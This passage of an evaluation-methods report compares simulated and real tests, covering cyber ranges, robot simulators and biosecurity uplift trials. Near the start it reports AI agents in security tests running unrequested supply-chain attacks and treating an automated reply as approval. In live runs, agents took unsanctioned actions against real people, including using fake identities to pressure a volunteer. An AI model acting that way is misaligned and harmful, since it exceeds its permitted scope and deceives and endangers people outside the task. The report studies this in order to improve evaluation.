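The simulated runs gave models difficult security challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated every tool, website and person, and AISI had switched off the tested models' safety classifiers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an unrequested attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none.

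The wording of the instructions had a large effect. OpenAI's system card reports that Astra showed this behaviour in 60 of 499 samples (12 per cent) when the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 (0.4 per cent) when they more explicitly ruled it out. The 12 per cent and 29.2 per cent figures may come from different sets of runs or use different definitions of an attack. Either way, a single rate for Astra is of little use unless the instructions are reported with it.

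Astra also often asked for permission and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A real user might have said no, so the simulation may overstate the danger from a supervised model and be more accurate for an unsupervised one.

AISI carried out the live runs in July 2026 while comparing two cyber ranges. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times and deliberately gave them internet access so they could download tools. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public project and used fake identities to press a volunteer to approve it, but the volunteer refused.

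Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The table breaks down the results by model and shows how the models' runs differed.

| | Simulated runs | Live-internet runs |
|---|---|---|
| What responded to the agents | Other language models | A practice network, real websites and real people |
| What the figures count | Runs with a completed supply-chain attack | Runs with any unsanctioned action against real targets |
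| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | 1 of 35 (2.9%) |
| Other models | GPT-6 Astra 29.2%, GPT-5.5 none | Mythos 5 9 of 43 (20.9%), five others 0 of 44 |

The simulated rate of 29.2 per cent is for Astra, but nearly all the live actions came from Mythos 5. The overall live rate of 8.2 per cent (10 of 122) also depends on how many runs AISI gave each model. Comparing the two rates therefore doesn't show that simulation exaggerates the danger more than threefold.

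GPT-5.6 Sol appears in both sets, but even its two rates measure different things. The live rate includes attempts that a volunteer rejected, whereas the simulated rate excludes them and relies on the emulator to decide whether the volunteer is fooled. The live rate is also very imprecise, with an exact 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.1 to 15 per cent. That interval assumes the runs were independent, but they weren't entirely, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

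The tasks differed too. According to OpenAI, the live prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and some systems they couldn't, but didn't explain how they could use the internet. In some runs, AISI also misconfigured the prompt, so the agent wrongly believed there was no permitted solution. AISI thinks this error only partly explains the behaviour, because agents sometimes acted the same way when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

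The programmer Simon Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and the disabled classifiers. Those conditions explain how the agents could reach real targets, but not why Mythos 5 did so in about a fifth of its runs while five other models with the same access never did. AISI says it can't be certain when the agents understood that their actions were real, and Astra often considered that its environment might be simulated.

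A matched design would use the same model, instructions, tools, safeguards and time limit in both settings, on a task with the same permitted solution. Evaluators would record attempts and successes separately, using the same definitions in both settings, and remove everything an agent left behind before the next run. The settings would differ only in what responds to the agent. Nobody should repeat the experiment on strangers, but evaluators could run real software on a closed network and pay informed volunteers to maintain the projects on it. They could also tell half the agents in each setting that it was a simulation, to separate the effect of that belief from the effect of the setting.

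Such a study would have to be large. If GPT-5.6 Sol's true rates were 6.3 per cent in one setting and 2.9 per cent in the other, evaluators would need about 600 runs in each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

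## How to check that a stand-in tracks the real capability

The most direct check is to run the same models on the stand-in and on the real task, then compare the results. Robotics researchers can do this safely. They want to test control programs in simulation because trials on physical robots are slow, but they can run those trials too.

### Simulated and real robots

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, scanned a laboratory, built a simulated copy of it, and tested nine navigation models in both. The models' success rates in the two settings had a correlation of only 0.18. (A correlation of 1 means the two sets of results rise together in a straight line, and 0 means they have no such relation.) The correlation was low mainly because the simulator let robots slide along walls they hit, and the models had learned to exploit this flaw by taking shortcuts that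 would have stopped a real robot. Changing a few of the simulator's settings raised the correlation to 0.844.

Kadian and colleagues also counted how often the simulator put two models in the wrong order. Nine models make 36 pairs. When they ranked the models by a score that also rewards short routes, the simulator got nine pairs wrong before the changes and five, or about one in seven, afterwards. The improvement still needs to be confirmed on new models, because someone who adjusts enough settings can make a simulator fit any nine results.

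Some of these mistakes matter more than others. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, proposed a measure that takes account of how different the two models really are:

violation for models i and j = |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| if the simulator puts them in the wrong order, otherwise 0

Here Rᵢ and Rⱼ are the models' real success rates. The mean maximum rank violation is each model's largest violation, averaged over all models. Ranking two models in the wrong order affects it much more if they succeed 20 and 80 per cent of the time than if they succeed 50 and 51 per cent of the time.

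Their simulator, SIMPLER, did well on both measures. For six control programs on one type of robot, the average correlation with real success was 0.924 and the average violation was 0.056. Another test, which was easier to run, measured how closely each program's movements matched recorded demonstrations. Its correlation was only 0.308. That test has the same weakness as a written exam, because a program's mistakes never affect what it faces next.

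### What a correlation can hide

A high correlation between a stand-in and the real capability can come mostly from differences between weak and strong models, but the evaluator needs to compare the strongest ones. In an invented example, six models take a written test, and groups of novices then use each model on a real laboratory task.

| Model | Score on the stand-in | Success rate on the real task |
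|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| D | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| E | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| F | 0.95 | 0.10 |

The correlation is 0.78 for all six models but 0.53 for the top three, and the two best are in the wrong order. A developer who applied the strictest safeguards only to the highest-scoring model would apply them to F, although people succeed twice as often with E. Other summary figures also make this error easy to miss. Of the 15 pairs of models, 14 are in the right order, and the mean maximum rank violation is only 0.033 because four of the six models have no violation. Evaluators therefore need to look at the individual results as well as the summary figures.

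None of these measures shows whether the stand-in's scores are close to the real success rates. If every real success rate in the table were half as high, the correlation and the ranking would stay the same. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), which describes a simulator for surgical robots, adds the mean bias error, the average of the simulated success rate minus the real one. In the invented example it is 0.58, so anyone who read the test scores as success rates would overestimate the real rates by 58 percentage points on average. Written test scores aren't meant to be read that way, but scores from a simulated laboratory might be.

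Six models is also a very small sample. A standard calculation gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −0.08 to 0.97 for the correlation of 0.78, and a correlation from three models means almost nothing by itself. The real success rates are uncertain too. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 10 and 20 per cent, researchers would need about 200 people using each model. Comparing just E and F would require about 400 people, but the whole Active Site trial had 153.

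Even a reliable correlation may reflect general ability instead of the skill the test is named for. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), a study of commonsense tests, therefore looks for incremental validity, which means that a test improves predictions of an outside outcome beyond what general measures of capability can predict alone.

### Newer simulators and matching failures

A check from one year may not hold for the next generation of models. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares SIMPLER with two newer simulators, using five recent control programs and nine tabletop tasks. The researchers varied the scene's appearance, the layout, the wording of the instructions and the objects, and ran 1,115 trials on a real robot. The table gives averages over these variations, except that SIMPLER had no test with new objects.

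| Simulator | Correlation of success rates | Correlation of rankings | Mean maximum rank violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.402 | 0.400 | 0.128 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.725 | 0.575 | 0.060 |
| REALM | 0.785 | 0.700 | 0.030 |

SIMPLER's correlation was less than half what it had been in 2024. The earlier result could still be right, since the robot, the tasks and the programs were all different, but the drop shows that calling a simulator "validated" means little without saying for which models and tasks. The averages also hide large differences between test conditions. VLA-Arena's ranking of the five programs matched the real one exactly when the wording of the instructions varied, but had no correlation with it when the scene's appearance varied.

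The researchers also compared how the programs failed. On the real robot, unfamiliar objects hurt performance most, followed by changes of layout. REALM reproduced this pattern, but in VLA-Arena changes of layout hurt most. The simulator that matched the real failures most closely also ranked the programs most accurately, although three simulators are too few to establish a rule. The same comparison would be useful for a cyber range. If adding a security team stops most attacks on real networks but hardly affects attacks on the range, the range is probably missing something, even if the overall success rates agree.

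Some programs may fail only because the simulator is unfamiliar. A little extra training in REALM raised the average correlation with real-world results from 0.785 to 0.878. But with 20 demonstrations for each task, the pattern of failures matched reality less well than with no extra training, which the researchers attribute to overfitting. Evaluators face a similar trade-off when they let a model practise on a test's software, because some practice removes an irrelevant difficulty but too much trains the model for that particular test.

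Newer simulators can still misjudge how often a system succeeds. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes a simulator that generates video of what a robot would see. In a comparison with over 1,600 real trials, it ranked eight versions of a control program accurately but predicted success rates that were too low. A developer could still use it to pick the best version, but an error in this direction would falsely reassure an evaluator trying to rule out a hazardous capability. Such errors aren't inevitable, since *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports predictions that differed from real success rates by an average of only 2.41 percentage points.

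### Harmless physical substitutes

A harmless physical substitute, such as Active Site's virus or the robot runs for ABC-Bench, needs a working laboratory and, if people take part, supervision and assessors who don't know which participants had AI. Its main weakness is that it may be easier or harder than the dangerous task. In a REALM experiment, replacing the banana that a robot had to pick up with five other objects, including a carrot and a hot dog, changed the programs' success rates but not their ranking. If laboratory work behaved in the same way, a harmless organism could show which of two models gives more help, but not how many people would succeed with a dangerous organism. This is only a possibility, because the robot experiment was entirely simulated and covered one task.

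A stand-in that is much too hard can't show which model is better. DeepMind's researchers had trouble telling control programs apart on unfamiliar objects because all of them did badly. With a set of harmless tasks of increasing difficulty, evaluators wouldn't have to guess the right difficulty for a single task. They would also see how quickly success falls as the tasks get harder, which is a better basis for estimating performance on the dangerous task than a single result.

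### Novices and experts

In a known-groups test, evaluators give the stand-in to people whose real ability they already know. If experienced virologists score no higher than history students on a test of virology skill, something is wrong with the test. The method is cheap, requires no dangerous materials and lets evaluators identify a bad test before any model takes it.

A gap between experts' and novices' scores is weaker evidence that the test is good, because the groups differ in many ways. Besides having more laboratory experience, virologists have read more papers, learned more vocabulary and sat more science exams. Adding a third group can help separate these influences. Suppose virologists average 60 per cent, novices 15 per cent, and editors of virology journals who have hardly worked at a bench 58 per cent. The test then mostly measures what people can learn by reading. If the editors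 averaged 25 per cent, it would be measuring something people usually gain in the laboratory.

Even then, the result might not apply to AI models. People who train as virologists tend to gain book knowledge and practical experience together, so a test of one can be a fair guide to the other, but a model may have only the book knowledge. Experts may also score low for irrelevant reasons, as some biologists did in the ABC-Bench comparison when they made programming mistakes.

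### Predictions made in advance

After a surprising trial result, people can usually find a reason to keep trusting the stand-in, such as unskilled participants or a badly chosen task. Recording predictions before the trial makes this harder. Parry and colleagues could show that forecasters had expected far too much from the AI in the Active Site trial only because they collected the forecasts before the results were known.

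But those forecasts tested people's judgement, which drew on much more than benchmark scores. To test a benchmark, evaluators would have to write down a rule that turns scores into predictions. They might predict that a model scoring 40 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test will raise novices' success rate by 5 to 15 percentage points, and agree to drop the rule if the results of two trials in a row fall outside this range.

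Li, Hsu and colleagues tested a prediction of this kind on a small scale. In simulation, one control program never succeeded with the robot arm's original colouring but succeeded 29.3 per cent of the time with a more realistic one, while another program was less sensitive to the arm's colour. The researchers then covered a real robot's arm in gift wrap, and the first program was again more sensitive to the change. A correct prediction is stronger evidence for the simulator than a match found afterwards, because the prediction could easily have failed.

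Evaluators should also fix the method of analysis in advance. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, examined whether economic benchmarks measure anything distinct from general test-taking ability. Under a rule chosen beforehand, the economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor. Yet with linear methods, which fitted best, describing models by several abilities predicted scores on an unseen economic benchmark better than a single general score did, while the single score predicted better with methods based on decision trees. An evaluator who chose the analysis after seeing the results could therefore have defended either answer.

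### Reading the logs

A system can get similar scores in simulated and real tests while behaving differently. In *X2Real* (2026), a robot program put a spoon into a bowl in 100 per cent of real trials and 80 per cent of simulated ones, but did it in different ways. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.96 for general manipulation tasks and 0.74 across all tasks. Finding where the two settings diverged requires a record of what happened in each attempt, because neither correlation shows this.

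*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) explains how logs can show whether a score reflects a model's ability and whether that ability would carry over to real use. In its examples, some agents scored too high on hacking puzzles because they found the answers in blog posts. Other scores were too low. A scoring fault in METR's tasks led to a 16 per cent underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and overly strict marking on another benchmark led to a 17 per cent underestimate for Opus 4.5.

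One case study tested agents on customer service tasks for a simulated airline. Agents had to complete each task in all five attempts, and errors and ambiguities in the tasks had caused the published results to understate what the agents could do by nearly 50 per cent.

Log analysis needs the full record: the instructions, every action and the response to it, and the grader's decision. In a trial with people, notebooks and conversations serve the same purpose. Rodriguez and colleagues used them to trace many cloning failures to wrong choices of DNA. Kirgis and colleagues advise deciding beforehand what the analysis should establish, because this determines how much evidence it needs. For example, one confirmed case is enough to show that an agent sometimes deletes a database, but estimating how often it does so requires a method that misses very few cases.

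Logs can't show how a model would react to something the test left out, such as an alert security team. A model's written reasoning may also omit why it acted. And people who read thousands of pages looking for a particular mistake will probably find it. Having two readers classify failures independently, without knowing which model produced them, would reduce this bias. Researchers should then test a suspected cause with an experiment. If bad plans caused most of the cloning failures, giving half of a new group of novices a correct plan should greatly raise that half's success rate.

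### Laboratory trials every six months

Laboratory trials are too slow to repeat for every new model. Four frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running. Luca Righetti, giving his personal view in a post for METR, proposes that developers keep running quick benchmarks on every new model. A separate programme of randomized trials, perhaps one every six months, would check whether those benchmarks still predict anything.

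The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Evaluators can rerun a benchmark on new models, but Righetti points out that models now beat most benchmarks within months, which limits how long they are useful. He thinks skilled staff are harder to find than money, since the trial needed four people's full attention for over a year.

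The cost comparison leaves out how little each trial contributes to calibrating a benchmark. Participants in the Active Site trial could use all the leading models, so the trial produced only one success rate for the whole group. At one result per trial and two trials a year, collecting the six points in the invented example would take three years, and by then the benchmark might be saturated. Righetti notes that giving participants another model is easy once they have been recruited, but measuring each model's effect separately requires a different group of people for each one. Including an older, weaker model would also help, because a benchmark that can't predict the difference between a weak model and a strong one is unlikely to predict smaller differences.

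A small number of real results can still correct a large number of simulated ones. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) applies a method called prediction-powered inference, which in its basic form is:

corrected estimate = average simulated result + average of (real result − simulated result) on the paired tasks

Suppose a robot succeeds on 70 per cent of 1,000 simulated tasks. Researchers repeat 50 of these with the real robot, which succeeds on 40 per cent, compared with 68 per cent for the same 50 in simulation. Subtracting this 28-point gap from 70 gives a corrected estimate of 42 per cent for all 1,000 tasks. This works only if the 50 tasks are representative of the 1,000. For the same reason, a correction based on harmless organisms may not hold for dangerous ones, and a correction for one AI model may be wrong for the next.

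Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a related shortcut: predicting uplift from a weighted sum of benchmark scores. Developers would run a human trial as an occasional check, or when the predicted uplift crossed a threshold. But estimating the weights takes many trials. With three benchmarks and three trials, a formula can usually match the results exactly even if the benchmarks have nothing to do with uplift. The trials are also noisy. In Vaccaro and colleagues' list of published results, Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet reports an uplift ratio of 2.1 for writing plans to acquire biological weapons, and a later trial of the same model reports 1.5.

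Righetti adds that waiting up to six months for the next trial is tolerable only if the developer can tighten safeguards when the result is bad and the risk in the meantime is low. A developer that has published a model's weights can't tighten safeguards on the copies people have already downloaded.

### Measuring how similar two tasks are

All these methods cover only tasks that are safe to measure. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a way to justify conclusions about a dangerous task, based on how closely a stand-in resembles it. In their example, experts describe each task with 18 numbers covering the kind of reasoning, subject knowledge, resources and risk involved. A formula turns two such descriptions into a similarity score. A stand-in would have to predict performance on similar tasks with an out-of-sample R² above 0.25 before anyone used it to draw conclusions about a dissimilar target.

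R² measures how much better a set of predictions is than always guessing the average:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) ÷ (sum of squared differences from the average)

Researchers calculate an "out-of-sample" value on results they did not use to make the prediction rule. A value of 0.25 is a low bar, because the typical error is then only 13 per cent smaller than from guessing the average (1 − √0.75). The paper's appendix sets a lower bar, a correlation of 0.25 between uplift on the stand-in and uplift on the target. A stand-in could meet it while accounting for only about 6 per cent of the variation in uplift on the target (0.25²).

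In the paper's worked example, making a harmless protein and planning to acquire biological materials that could be misused get a similarity score of 0.78. Their descriptions differ by no more than 0.2 on 14 of the features, but by 0.4 to 0.6 on the four that concern risk, such as how easily others would detect the activity. The score is therefore high even though the tasks differ most on the features that make one of them dangerous.

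Vaccaro and colleagues convert the similarity score of 0.78 into an 88 per cent probability that the stand-in is valid, but they state that the constants in this calculation are only illustrative. The same constants would give two tasks with a similarity of zero a 68 per cent probability, so the 88 per cent isn't evidence about any real stand-in. To find realistic constants, researchers would have to measure uplift on both the stand-in and the target in many pairs of tasks. They can do this when both tasks are harmless, but not when the target is dangerous, which is when the method is needed.

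A stand-in that meets the bar on harmless tasks may not meet it on a dangerous one. Suppose a written test predicts novices' success on 20 harmless laboratory tasks with an R² of 0.40, but the dangerous project also requires getting a controlled material without being noticed, and nearly everyone fails at that. The test would then be almost no help in predicting who would complete the project. It could also underestimate the danger if attackers can recruit someone to do a step that stopped most of the novices.

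Adding more harmless tasks won't remove this problem, because researchers exclude the dangerous ones from the sample for being dangerous. They can still check whether predictions get worse as tasks become less similar. If R² falls from 0.50 for close matches to 0.10 for distant ones, researchers have little reason to trust the stand-in for tasks that are even less similar. If R² stays at 0.50, extending the stand-in to those tasks is more reasonable, though still uncertain.

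Robotics has a milder version of the problem. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) explains that a full check of its simulator would require the real-world trials that the simulator was built to replace. Its researchers checked one task, on which two programs succeeded both in simulation and in the real world, and a third failed in both. DeepMind's researchers used their simulator to look for unsafe behaviour that would be risky to provoke on real hardware. They then reproduced some of it on a real robot, a kind of real-world check that biosecurity researchers can't do.

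### Writing down the argument

Since no single study connects a test score to a real attack, evaluators need to record which part of the connection each study supports. Michael Kane, a specialist in educational measurement, developed a method for this called argument-based validation. The tester first writes down every inference between a person's answers and the decision based on them, then looks for evidence for each, especially the most doubtful. Kane usually lists four inferences: scoring, generalisation to similar tasks, extrapolation to the world outside the test, and the decision.

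Salaudeen and colleagues recommend that AI evaluators state their claim and say whether it concerns something measurable or an abstract ability. They then ask evaluators to say whether the evidence supports the claim directly or only through an assumption about such an ability.

The table applies Kane's approach to a developer who wants to release a model without extra safeguards because it scored low on a written virology test. The table divides extrapolation in two because harmless laboratory work can test only part of it.

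| Inference | What the developer has to assume | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The low score wasn't caused by refusals, faulty marking or poor elicitation | Logs, and tests of a version that doesn't refuse |
| Generalisation | The model would also do badly on other virology questions | Withheld questions, like those for WMDP |
| Extrapolation to the laboratory | Novices would get little help from it with a harmless virus | Trials like Active Site's, with a separate group for each model |
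| Extrapolation to an attack | The same would be true of a dangerous virus and someone who means harm | Results on harmless tasks of increasing difficulty, but no direct test |
| Decision | The remaining risk is low enough to release the model without safeguards | Estimates of how many people would try, and of the cost of being wrong |

Another thousand virology questions would strengthen the second inference but not the fourth. The Active Site trial supports the third for models from mid-2025, but a developer would need to justify applying it to a model from late 2026.

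The method depends on the developer listing its inferences honestly. A developer could leave out the inference with the least support, or word it so vaguely that almost any study seems to cover it. An outside reviewer should therefore check the list before looking at the evidence, and the developer should say for each inference what result would change its decision.
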